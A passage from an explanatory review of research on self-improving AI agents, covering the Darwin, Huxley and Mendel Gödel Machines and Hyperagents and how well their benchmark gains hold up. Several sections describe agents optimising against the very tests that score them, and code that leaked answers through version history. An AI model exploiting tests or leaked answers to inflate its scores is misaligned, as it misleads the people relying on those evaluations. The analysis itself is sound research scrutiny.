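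| Share of attempts that gave a viable agent | SWE-bench, first half | SWE-bench, second half | SWE-bench, whole run | Polyglot, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43% | 55% | 49% | 75% |
| Fixed improver | 42% | 23% | 33% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues report similar overall figures for SWE-bench, 51.3% and 32.5%. The rates in the first half are almost equal, as expected, since both versions begin with the same improver. Across both benchmarks, the fixed improver's success rate fell as the agents it edited improved, but the full system's did not. The difference between these trends is more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

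The fixed improver may have done worse because it kept the starting agent's whole-file editor, which becomes riskier to use as files get longer. Later agents had longer code but could also replace a single piece of text. If the editor is the main reason, engineers could get much of the benefit by giving the fixed improver a better one at the start. The fixed-improver control would then have measured the effect of keeping a bad tool more than the value of continual self-improvement.

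Self-editing did not help by itself. Agents in the no-archive run also edited themselves, but only 32.5% of their attempts were viable, the same share as with the fixed improver. Those agents never became much better than the starting agent, so their editing tools were probably no better either.

Higher viability can still raise the final score. In He's simulation, the full system's median best score was seven points above the fixed improver's, although the average edit had zero effect on the score in both. The assumed spread of effects was also nearly the same, at 6.4 and 6.1 points, so most of the seven-point difference must come from having more viable agents to select from. On this account, self-reference contributed to the 11-point gap by supplying more viable agents, without making them better on average.

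At the start, about 43% of attempts produced a viable agent. No improver can succeed more than 100% of the time, so greater reliability can multiply the number of viable agents per attempt by at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3. If candidates' scores have a spread of 6.4 points, raising the number of candidates from 40 to 93 would increase the expected gain from a single round of selection by about two points. More candidates would also allow more rounds, but their supply could not keep accelerating.

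The limit applies to improvement over the starting rate. Self-editing can have a larger advantage over a fixed improver whose rate keeps falling, and on Polyglot its overall rate was already more than three times the fixed improver's. In a much longer run, a fixed improver might become unable to edit its descendants at all. Self-editing would then be necessary for progress to continue, even if it never raised the rate above its starting level.

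### Fixed improvers in newer systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits came from models released in 2024, and newer models may make better edits. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent to run on newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Agents edited themselves for ten generations, guided only by records of earlier editing sessions. Benchmark scores did not influence which agents survived, so selection by score could not have produced the gains.

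The two final agents from each search averaged a higher score than the starting agent on all three benchmarks, with both sets of models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's no-archive run, by contrast, unselected edits produced almost no improvement. This difference suggests that the average edit from a newer model may be useful by itself.

Yang and colleagues also ran a fixed-improver control, in which the starting agent made every edit but could read the same kind of records. They tested the results on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

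| Models | Starting agent | Fixed improver | Self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

Self-editing scored higher with both sets of models, by 1.7 and 2.9 points, or four and seven more solved tasks out of 240 attempts across the two agents in each search. Each version ran once per set of models, so the advantage could be noise, though its direction agrees with the Darwin Gödel Machine's control. A new tool for reading long records of past edits helped the OpenAI agents revise themselves, but they never used it on benchmark tasks, so an improver can evidently gain abilities that a task score does not measure directly.

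*Skill∞* (2026) reports a larger difference. It describes a system that writes and revises instruction files, called skills, for other agents. The system can also improve the procedure it follows to revise skills, which is itself a set of instructions. Agents passed an average of 55.9% of test tasks over five attempts with the original procedure and 60.7% with the revised one. The revision added a stricter check, which let the system count a failure as fixed only if a new attempt showed progress on it, not merely because the skill now mentioned it.

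## The Huxley-Gödel and Mendel Gödel Machines: choosing better parents and better evidence

Selection accounts for so much of the improvement in these loops that a better rule for choosing parents might raise scores even if the edits stayed the same. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use an agent's own score as a guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found the score to be a weak guide. Their system, released in October 2025, scores an agent by the results of its whole line of descent. The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 keeps this rule and changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself.

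### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, and Wang and colleagues borrow the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define the clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum taken over every agent a′ in a's clade when the search ends

U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that a′ solves, and E is an average over the ways the search might unfold. Suppose one agent scores 30% but its descendants will probably reach 60%, while another scores 45% but its descendants will probably stall at 50%. The 30% agent has the higher CMP.

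Nobody can observe this average directly, so after each search finished, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They measured how well each system's criterion for choosing parents correlated with that score. The weighted figures give more influence to agents with more test results.

| Criterion | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
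|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's run | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade's results, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's run | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.444 means an agent's own score accounts for about 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The clade's results were a better predictor in every column, though the unweighted advantage on SWE-bench was small.

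To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left the best descendant's branch out of the clade's results. If an agent had three children and the best descendant came from the second, they predicted its score from the first and third branches only. The comparison still favours the clade, because the search must create and test those other branches before their results exist, while an agent's own score is available much earlier.

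The correlations also seem to come from very few agents. SICA tests each agent on all 60 tasks, and its SWE-bench run broke down after 360 tests, enough for six agents. If the 0.444 correlation comes from that run, it describes at most five agents with descendants. Better evidence comes from He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, which found no sign that higher-scoring agents made better edits.

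An agent may have a high CMP without being good at improving agents. Its descendants inherit its code, so they could do well because that code was a good starting point for any competent editor. Separating the agent's skill as an editor from the quality of its code would require giving several agents the same code to edit, or running a control with a fixed improver, and Wang and colleagues report neither.

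### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove a connection between CMP and the original Gödel machine. Their theorem states that anyone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's benchmark score counts, and nothing earned along the way matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or what happened before.
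- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this simplified setting, the machine has a parent and a child at each step and chooses one of them to produce the next child. When the budget runs out, it returns one of the last two agents. After each choice, the final agent can only be the chosen agent or one of its descendants, so its expected score is the chosen agent's CMP. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP at each step is therefore the best possible policy.

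The proof is short because the assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. His machine ran only once, in a changing environment, and searching for proofs took time it could have spent earning reward. The theorem also concerns the true CMP, which depends on future edits. Because the theorem does not bound the error in estimating CMP, it does not show that the working system comes close to a Gödel machine.

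The system's estimate is the share of tests that the clade has passed so far, which can differ a lot from the best score the clade will reach. Suppose one agent has four descendants. One passes 18 of 20 tests, and the other three pass four of 20 each, so together they pass 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Another agent's four descendants each pass eight of 20, or 40%. The second clade gets the higher estimate, even though the first contains an agent that scores 90%.

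Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving strong agents more tests. If the search had stopped testing the three weak descendants after each had solved one of five tasks, the first clade would have passed 21 of 35 tests, or 60%.

### The sampling rule

To choose a parent, the system counts the tests that each agent and all its descendants have passed (n_s) and failed (n_f). It then draws a random number for each agent from

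Beta(τ(1 + n_s), τ(1 + n_f))

and the agent with the highest number produces the next child. A Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible given a set of results, and it narrows as results accumulate. Its mean here is (1 + n_s)/(2 + n_s + n_f). The method, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the agent with the best record but sometimes tries one whose record is short or mediocre.

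The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It begins at 1, reaches 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth is left. A larger τ narrows every distribution, so the search explores less as it nears its end.

Here is an example with invented results, at the start of a search when τ is 1.

| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Clade total | Distribution | Mean |
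|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 20 | 8 of 40 | 18 of 60 | Beta(19, 43) | 0.31 |
| Y | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 | 32 of 60 | Beta(33, 29) | 0.53 |

Y gets the higher number in more than 99% of draws, although X has the higher score. SICA's rule would choose X. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would also favour X, by 0.50 to 0.27, if both agents had the same number of viable children.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent on a whole batch of tasks as soon as it is created, even if the agent fails the first nine tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and picks the agent for each test with a similar Beta draw, based on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. By that rule, 800 tests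 support about 55 agents, compared with about 13 if each agent were tested 60 times.

With so few tests per agent, luck can easily produce a perfect record. Running many tests in parallel also inflates early scores, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests, after which their pass rates dropped quickly. The system therefore makes its final choice by taking an estimate from the low end of each agent's Beta distribution and returning the agent with the highest one. This way, a strong record over many tasks can beat a perfect record over three or four.

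### Results with the same budget

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, models and limit of 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 edited the agents and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of the open model Qwen3-Coder did the editing and solving. CPU-hours measure the processor time reserved for each run.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
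|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks on each. (The Polyglot count assumes 59 exercises, which fits the reported percentages.) Wang and colleagues report one result per system, without error bars, and a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. The table is therefore weak evidence that the new rule finds better agents.

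The saving in processor time is much larger, at 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot. Since every completed run used the same number of tests, the saving probably comes mostly from keeping all the processors busy. This is useful to anyone paying for a search, but it provides little evidence about CMP.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* compares choosing parents by their clades' results with choosing them by their own scores, using twelve runs in each of four settings. The clade method produced better agents in all four, by 0.9 to 3.6 points on held-out tasks. Both methods had the same number of tests, but the own-score method spent most of its tests on a preliminary calibration stage and created only 24 agents in the main search, while the clade method created 144 or 176. The extra agents could explain the clade method's better results.

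### A longer run and new tasks

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine a budget of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The starting agent had only a tool for running commands, and the agents used GPT-5 mini to solve the tasks. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. This put the improved agent ahead of every human-designed agent that used GPT-5 mini on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Part of the gain may be due to luck and adaptation to the benchmark, because the search chose agents using the same tasks.

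The held-out test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 similar problems. Wang and colleagues removed the 93 that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 207 new ones. The starting agent solved 34.8% of them and the evolved agent 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. SWE-agent, a well-known human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. Automatic search roughly matched a good human design, as it had in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with OpenHands.

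With the larger GPT-5 model, the evolved agent solved 48.8% of the new tasks, compared with 48.3% for the best verified entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues base their claim of human-level agent design on this comparison, but the two entries use different models. They also don't report how the starting agent does with GPT-5, so the result cannot show how much the evolved scaffold contributed. The same omission affects their score of 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of more recent problems, where the previous best was 24.7%.

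### Editing from more than one attempt

The Huxley-Gödel Machine improves the choice of parent but still shows it just one failed attempt before each edit. A single failure can be misleading, since it may come from a quirk of the task, and He found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits did not tend to repair the failures that prompted them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use the records that the search has already collected to give the agent something to compare. They name the system after Gregor Mendel, who studied inheritance through controlled crosses of pea plants. It has three ways of preparing an edit:

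- **Clonal mutation** shows the agent one failed attempt, as earlier systems do.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** shows the agent its own attempts at two tasks, at least one of them a failure, and asks for a change that addresses the pattern. A reaction norm is the biologist's term for how one genotype behaves in different environments.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** shows the agent how an agent from another branch of the archive attempted the same task. If only one of them succeeded, the one that failed makes the edit. If both failed, the agent from the stronger line does.

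In hybridization, the failing agent reads the other agent's attempt and writes its own version of whatever seems to have helped, rather than splicing in the other agent's code. When all three methods are possible, the system uses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time.

In one case from the Polyglot run, two branches failed a JavaScript exercise called "queen-attack". One of them later began treating the tests as a strict specification, copying function names, expected values and error messages exactly, and then solved the exercise. The system showed that attempt to an agent on a third branch, which had also failed. That agent's child adopted the same approach and solved the exercise too.

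Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparison should help. Suppose a scaffold has 100 features, each right or wrong, and every task depends on five of them. If one wrong feature causes a failure, an editor who sees only that failure has a 20% chance of identifying the faulty feature. If a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be among the features that both tasks depend on. Besides the faulty one, the tasks share only 4 × 4/99, or about 0.16, features on average, so the chance of identifying the fault rises to at least 86%.

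The argument depends on the two failures having a common cause, which the editor cannot know in advance. If they don't, an editor that looks only at what the tasks share could miss both faults. Liu and colleagues also simulated whole searches, but they assumed that comparison succeeds between one and two times as often as clonal mutation. When they assumed equal success rates, the new system did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Only runs on real tasks can show whether comparison helps in practice.

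### From 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot

Liu and colleagues ran both systems on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Both searches started from the same agent, and each had 200 tests and 24 edits. On the Polyglot subset, the score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 93.2% with the Mendel Gödel Machine. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and 78.3% respectively, so the newer system led by three tasks.

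After the search, the best Polyglot agent solved 210 of all 225 exercises, or 93.3%. The full set includes the 59 exercises used in the search, but the agent must have done about as well on the rest. If it again solved 55 of the 59, it solved 155 of the other 166, which is also 93%. This is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to those 59. However, the often-quoted rise from 50.8% to 93.3% compares scores on different sets of exercises, because the starting score comes from the 59 alone.

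Much of the gain may come from access to tests. The starting agent writes its answer in a single pass. The winning agent reads the exercise's test files, lists the names and error messages they require, writes a solution, runs the tests and uses the output to attempt up to five repairs. Liu and colleagues say that agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search. But if the tests the agent runs also decide its score, it can check its answer before submitting it, and its score is not comparable with those of agents that can't. Their comparison with GPT-5, which scored lower on the public leaderboard, has the same problem, because the leaderboard allows only two attempts.

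The ablations on the Polyglot subset are hard to reconcile with the idea that each new kind of evidence helps by itself.

| Version | Kinds of edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | All three | 93.2% |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | Clonal, hybridization | 79.7% |
| Without hybridization | Clonal, reaction-norm | 74.6% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clonal only | 77.9% |

Removing either new method lowered the score by at least 13 points, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that both contribute. But the versions with one new method did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither. The methods may work only in combination, but a simpler explanation is that the full system's run happened to find the test-and-repair loop and the other runs did not find as good a version. Each version seems to have run once, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost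 of the experiments limited the number of repeats.

The ablations also show how unreliable scores are during such a short search. The agent chosen without hybridization passed 88% of its first 16 tests but scored 74.6% on the whole subset.

The system can give extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, so that different branches attempt the same difficult tasks and there are more shared results to compare. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues set this weight to 1, the same as for every other task, so the feature did not affect the results.

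### Which gains carried over

Liu and colleagues then tested the finished scaffolds on new tasks and with new models. The SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual rows use agents from the Polyglot search, and each covers 60 tasks. The other rows use agents from the SWE-bench Verified search.

| Test | Model | Tasks new to the agent? | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
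| SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The held-out results on SWE-bench Pro and Multilingual are the strongest evidence for the Mendel Gödel Machine. Its agent solved 49 of the 120 tasks, compared with 35 for the starting agent and 34 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent. These gaps are about twice their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's 27-point gain on Polyglot did not carry over to these tasks.

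With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evolved scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 45.0% to 75.0%. The search had used the same tasks, so the result shows transfer to a new model but not to new tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold raised the score by 25 points instead of 30, which suggests that most of the benefit came from fixing weaknesses that both searches found. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may help explain why it started so far below the smaller Qwen model and had more to gain from a structured workflow.

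The evolved Polyglot scaffold scored 96.9% on all 225 exercises with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues do not give the starting scaffold's score with that model, so the improvement from evolving the scaffold is unknown.

Liu and colleagues also tried a different model for the search itself. Qwen3-Coder-Next is larger than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and specialized for programming, but weaker at general reasoning. Its agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 33.3% to 41.7%, and the researchers conclude that diagnosing an agent's faults takes reasoning ability beyond coding skill. That is plausible, but the experiment barely supports it, because the agents gained five tasks, compared with six for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and most of the difference in final scores existed at the start.

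### Sharing experience and scoring edits in advance

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) also lets branches learn from one another. It chooses two parents at a time by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those its nearest rivals solve. Both parents see each other's past code changes, failed attempts and results before they edit themselves. The best agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the researchers' version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% with the same number of agents and the same models. The 71.0% is consistent with a test on all 500 tasks, but the 56.7% only with a test on 60, so the gap between them is unreliable. Comparing the third-best agents is fairer, because both were apparently tested on the same 60 tasks, and the result still favours sharing,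 by 63.3% to 48.3%. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best drew on nine, so useful tools did spread between branches. The total rise from 20.0% to 71.0% is much weaker evidence of self-improvement, because Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run.

Since testing is the main expense, researchers have also looked for ways to judge agents before running many tests. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge compares agents in pairs, and a statistical model turns the wins into a ranking that guides the choice of parents. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) scores each edit before running it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's formula cannot do this, because it gives every untested agent Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5, whatever its edit contains. The new method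 first tests 96 sample edits and fits a linear formula that predicts an edit's success from the parent's score and eight numbers summarizing the text of the change. It then generates eight edits per round and runs only the most promising one. Over twelve runs with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the final agents solved 87.0% of held-out problems, compared with 85.1% when the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule chose the parents. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the methods may be equally good. The predictions were poor, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 between predicted and measured quality, but poor predictions can still be better than picking one of the eight edits at random.

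## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure itself editable

The loops that followed the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly kept its focus on coding agents and its assumption that a better coder is a better self-editor. That assumption is much less plausible for other skills. An agent can become a good reviewer of research papers by following a better checklist and still be no better at rewriting Python. A loop that keeps the best reviewers therefore doesn't tend to keep the best self-editors.

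The Darwin Gödel Machine is also difficult to use outside coding because its agents cannot edit the step that proposes changes, and that step's prompt asks for better coding ability. An engineer could rewrite the prompt for each new field or build a second program to improve it, but nothing would improve the second program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues put the proposal step inside the code that the agent can edit.

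### One program for both jobs

A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The solver does the tasks that determine the system's score. The improver edits the whole program, including its own code and prompt. In each round, the system draws a parent program from an archive, the parent's improver edits a copy of that program, and the copy joins the archive if it runs.

Suppose an improver adds a function that summarizes earlier test results and puts the summary into its own prompt. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not make this change. The child's score may stay the same because its solver is the same, but when the child becomes a parent, its improver's prompt will show which tasks went wrong.

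The starting hyperagent is simple. Its solver makes one request to a language model and returns the answer. Its improver is a model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool can already replace an exact piece of text, so the loop could not rediscover that ability, which was probably the most valuable discovery in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run.

The agents cannot change the language models, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. That rule resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into selection weights, but the curve's midpoint is the average score of the top three agents instead of 50%. If those three average 80%, an agent scoring 80% gets nearly twice the weight of one scoring 70%, if both have the same number of children. With a midpoint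 of 50%, it would get only 8% more.

### Coding, paper review and robot training

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues used the same models and 80 rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Over five runs, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on all 225 exercises, or from roughly 7% to 25% on those outside the search set. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. The hyperagents gained slightly more but started and finished lower, and none of their five runs reached 30.7%. Making the improver editable therefore brought no clear advantage in coding, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption is most plausible.

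*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the code of both systems accidentally gave agents access to answers in the version history of the files they worked on. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the fault in the hyperagent code. The models in these experiments may never have exploited the fault, but it makes both systems' Polyglot scores less certain.

The main experiments combined two other kinds of work in a single run of 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and a training algorithm then teaches the robot to raise that score. During the search, the agent had to make the robot walk forward. In the held-out test, it had to write a different reward function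 that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians with 95% bootstrap confidence intervals. With only five runs, each interval stretches from the worst run to the best, so if two intervals do not overlap, every run of one method beat every run of the other. If two methods were equally good, the chance that every run of a particular one would beat every run of the other is 1 in 252.

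| Version | Paper review, held-out test | Robot reward design, held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
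| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In both kinds of work, every hyperagent run beat every run with a fixed improver, every run without an archive and every run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. This is much stronger statistical evidence than that from the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, most of which were run only once.

The robot scores also reflect a difference in behaviour. The hand-written reward function rewards height directly, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping can score higher, but the robot has to crouch first, and rewarding height alone discourages crouching. The hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that produced jumping, while the hand-customized version often got stuck on functions that only made the robot stand tall.

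### An improver that could not see the results

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Guessing would score about 0.5, since one agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. Better judgement may therefore account for about 20 percentage points of the rise, and correct formatting for the rest.

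The fixed improver's low score needs a similar correction. A median of zero means that in most runs, 100 rounds of editing did not produce an agent with readable answers. The starting improver's prompt helps explain this. The system supplies the location of earlier test results, but the prompt omits it and includes only the code's location and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The model therefore isn't told that every answer comes out unreadable, and a programmer would also struggle to fix unfamiliar software without that information.

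The self-editing improvers overcame this by adding code that read the results and put them into their prompts. An engineer could have made the same change in a few lines. The hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine gives a rough idea of how much such help improves scores. Its rewritten diagnosis step receives the solver's code, a description of the task, a score report and a log of the agent's work. With this step, the system scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents' medians were higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

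The control experiment is therefore good evidence that self-reference greatly helped a very poor improver, but weak evidence that it helps a competent one. Self-reference still has a practical benefit, because the hyperagents matched an engineer's customization without needing an engineer.

### What the improvers added

Some improvers wrote tools for their own use. One recorded every generation's score and calculated whether recent scores were rising. Another kept a memory file with conclusions as well as scores. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next edit should combine their strengths. Several improvers adjusted their plans to the number of rounds left, with large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

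An improver also added a warning to its own prompt to check for lopsided answers after it found the agent that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. This check is useful for improving any classifier, although engineers already run it routinely.

The solvers changed too. The paper-reviewing agents began with instructions to be "rigorous and critical", which worked unreliably. In generation 54, the system concluded that models need "structured processes, not attitude instructions", and the agents switched to a checklist of weaknesses followed by explicit decision rules. In the robot task, generation 8 added a list of the simulator's variables, which stopped the agent from writing functions that used variables that didn't exist.

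Agents that can edit their improver do not always do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran hyperagents on a set of tasks called Combat and classified the 80 suggestions they retained. None concerned the improver, although the agents were allowed to change the whole codebase. In three variants of another system that explicitly allowed the improver to revise itself, between 20.5% and 45.2% of retained suggestions concerned the improver. Those variants scored at most 1.326 on held-out tasks, compared with 1.433 for the hyperagents. The systems started from different code, so the scores do not show that editing the improver was harmful, but they do show that it was not necessary for a good result.

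### Measuring an improver directly

To assess the improver separately from the solver, Zhang and colleagues define a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed improver M starts from a solver A and produces up to k new solvers, working from A and its descendants:

imp@k(M, A) = score(best new solver) − score(A)

The best solver is the one that scores highest on validation tasks, but both scores in the formula come from separate test tasks. If an improver starts from a solver that scores 0.20 and the best of its 50 new solvers scores 0.45, its imp@50 is 0.25. M never changes during the test, so the measure reflects M's existing skill at improving solvers, not its ability to improve itself further.

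The test task was grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which the earlier search had not used. The agent reads a problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a candidate's solution, then gives a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7, which must match a human expert's.

Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. They chose it by the progress of its descendants on the old tasks, using the growth score

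G(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d, over all descendants j of agent i

where α is an agent's score and d the number of edits between i and j. A descendant ten points better than its ancestor adds six points to this average if it is one edit away, but only about two if it is three edits away. The formula favours agents that quickly led to better ones.

Each transferred hyperagent then had 50 rounds to produce a good grader. To find out which part mattered, Zhang and colleagues also transferred the solver and the improver separately, pairing each with the original version of the other.

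| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Solver only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The comparison between "neither" and "improver only" is the most direct test in any of these systems of whether the ability to improve can itself be improved. Both conditions start from the same solver, allow the same number of new agents and use the same language models, so only the improver differs. This comparison separates an agent's skill as an editor from the quality of the code it passes on, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure could not do. The Self-Taught Optimizer's transfer test had a similar design, but it covered only one improver, which sampled three times as many answers as the original. Here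 all five improvers came from independent runs, and each did far better than any of the originals.

Agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0.0 on the same test. They had done well on paper review and robot training, but with a diagnosis step that people had adapted to those tasks. That success had not made them better at making improvements in a new field.

Two runs with the same number of rounds can use different amounts of computation, because an evolved improver can make more calls to the language model in each round, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with matched budgets for later work. *MetaShare* (2026), a successor system, found its best paper reviewer after 36 rounds instead of the hyperagents' 100, but it runs three improvers in each round, so the total amount of self-editing was about the same. *MetaShare* also took most of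 the hyperagents' results from the original paper instead of rerunning them.

### How much of the 0.630 is one obstacle

As in paper review, the starting solver scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers were in the wrong format. Of the 20 results in the table, eleven are at least 0.54 and nine are at most 0.19. Gradual differences in skill would probably have produced some scores in between. The gap suggests that most of the benefit came from getting past one obstacle, after which almost any grader built on the same model scored around 0.6.

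Reading the test results and noticing that none of the answers count is a real skill, and it is general enough to carry over from robots to mathematics, but an improver can gain it only once. The experiment does not show whether the transferred improvers would still beat the original if someone fixed the format or told the original to read the results.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a transferred improver on a solver that already worked. They started with ProofAutoGrader, a prompt that human experts had written for the same benchmark, and ran the full loop for 200 rounds. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the 100 test tasks and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search. The new grader was better at recognizing solutions that deserve an intermediate mark but somewhat worse at recognizing fully correct ones. The gain over the experts' prompt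 is modest but useful, though without a matching run by the original improver, we can't tell how much of it came from the transferred improver's earlier experience.

### Did the improvements compound?

To test whether improvements compound, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep editing both parts of themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. Those that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for those that started from the original hyperagent. The difference, three tasks out of 100, is not statistically significant.

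The transferred hyperagents' large advantage at 50 rounds had nearly disappeared by round 200, presumably because the original hyperagents had by then developed the improvements that the transferred ones started with. If better improvers kept producing still better improvers, the early lead should have grown.

A comparison with the imp@50 test also provides no positive evidence of compounding. In that test, transferred improvers that were held fixed brought the score to 0.630 in 50 rounds. With self-editing and four times as many rounds, the median was 0.640. The grading task may have left little room above that level, since even the experts' prompt scored only 0.670, so a better improver might not have scored much higher.

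Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvements may accumulate across runs. They describe self-accelerating progress as a long-term motivation, but write that their results do not yet establish it and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

### Editing the rules of the search

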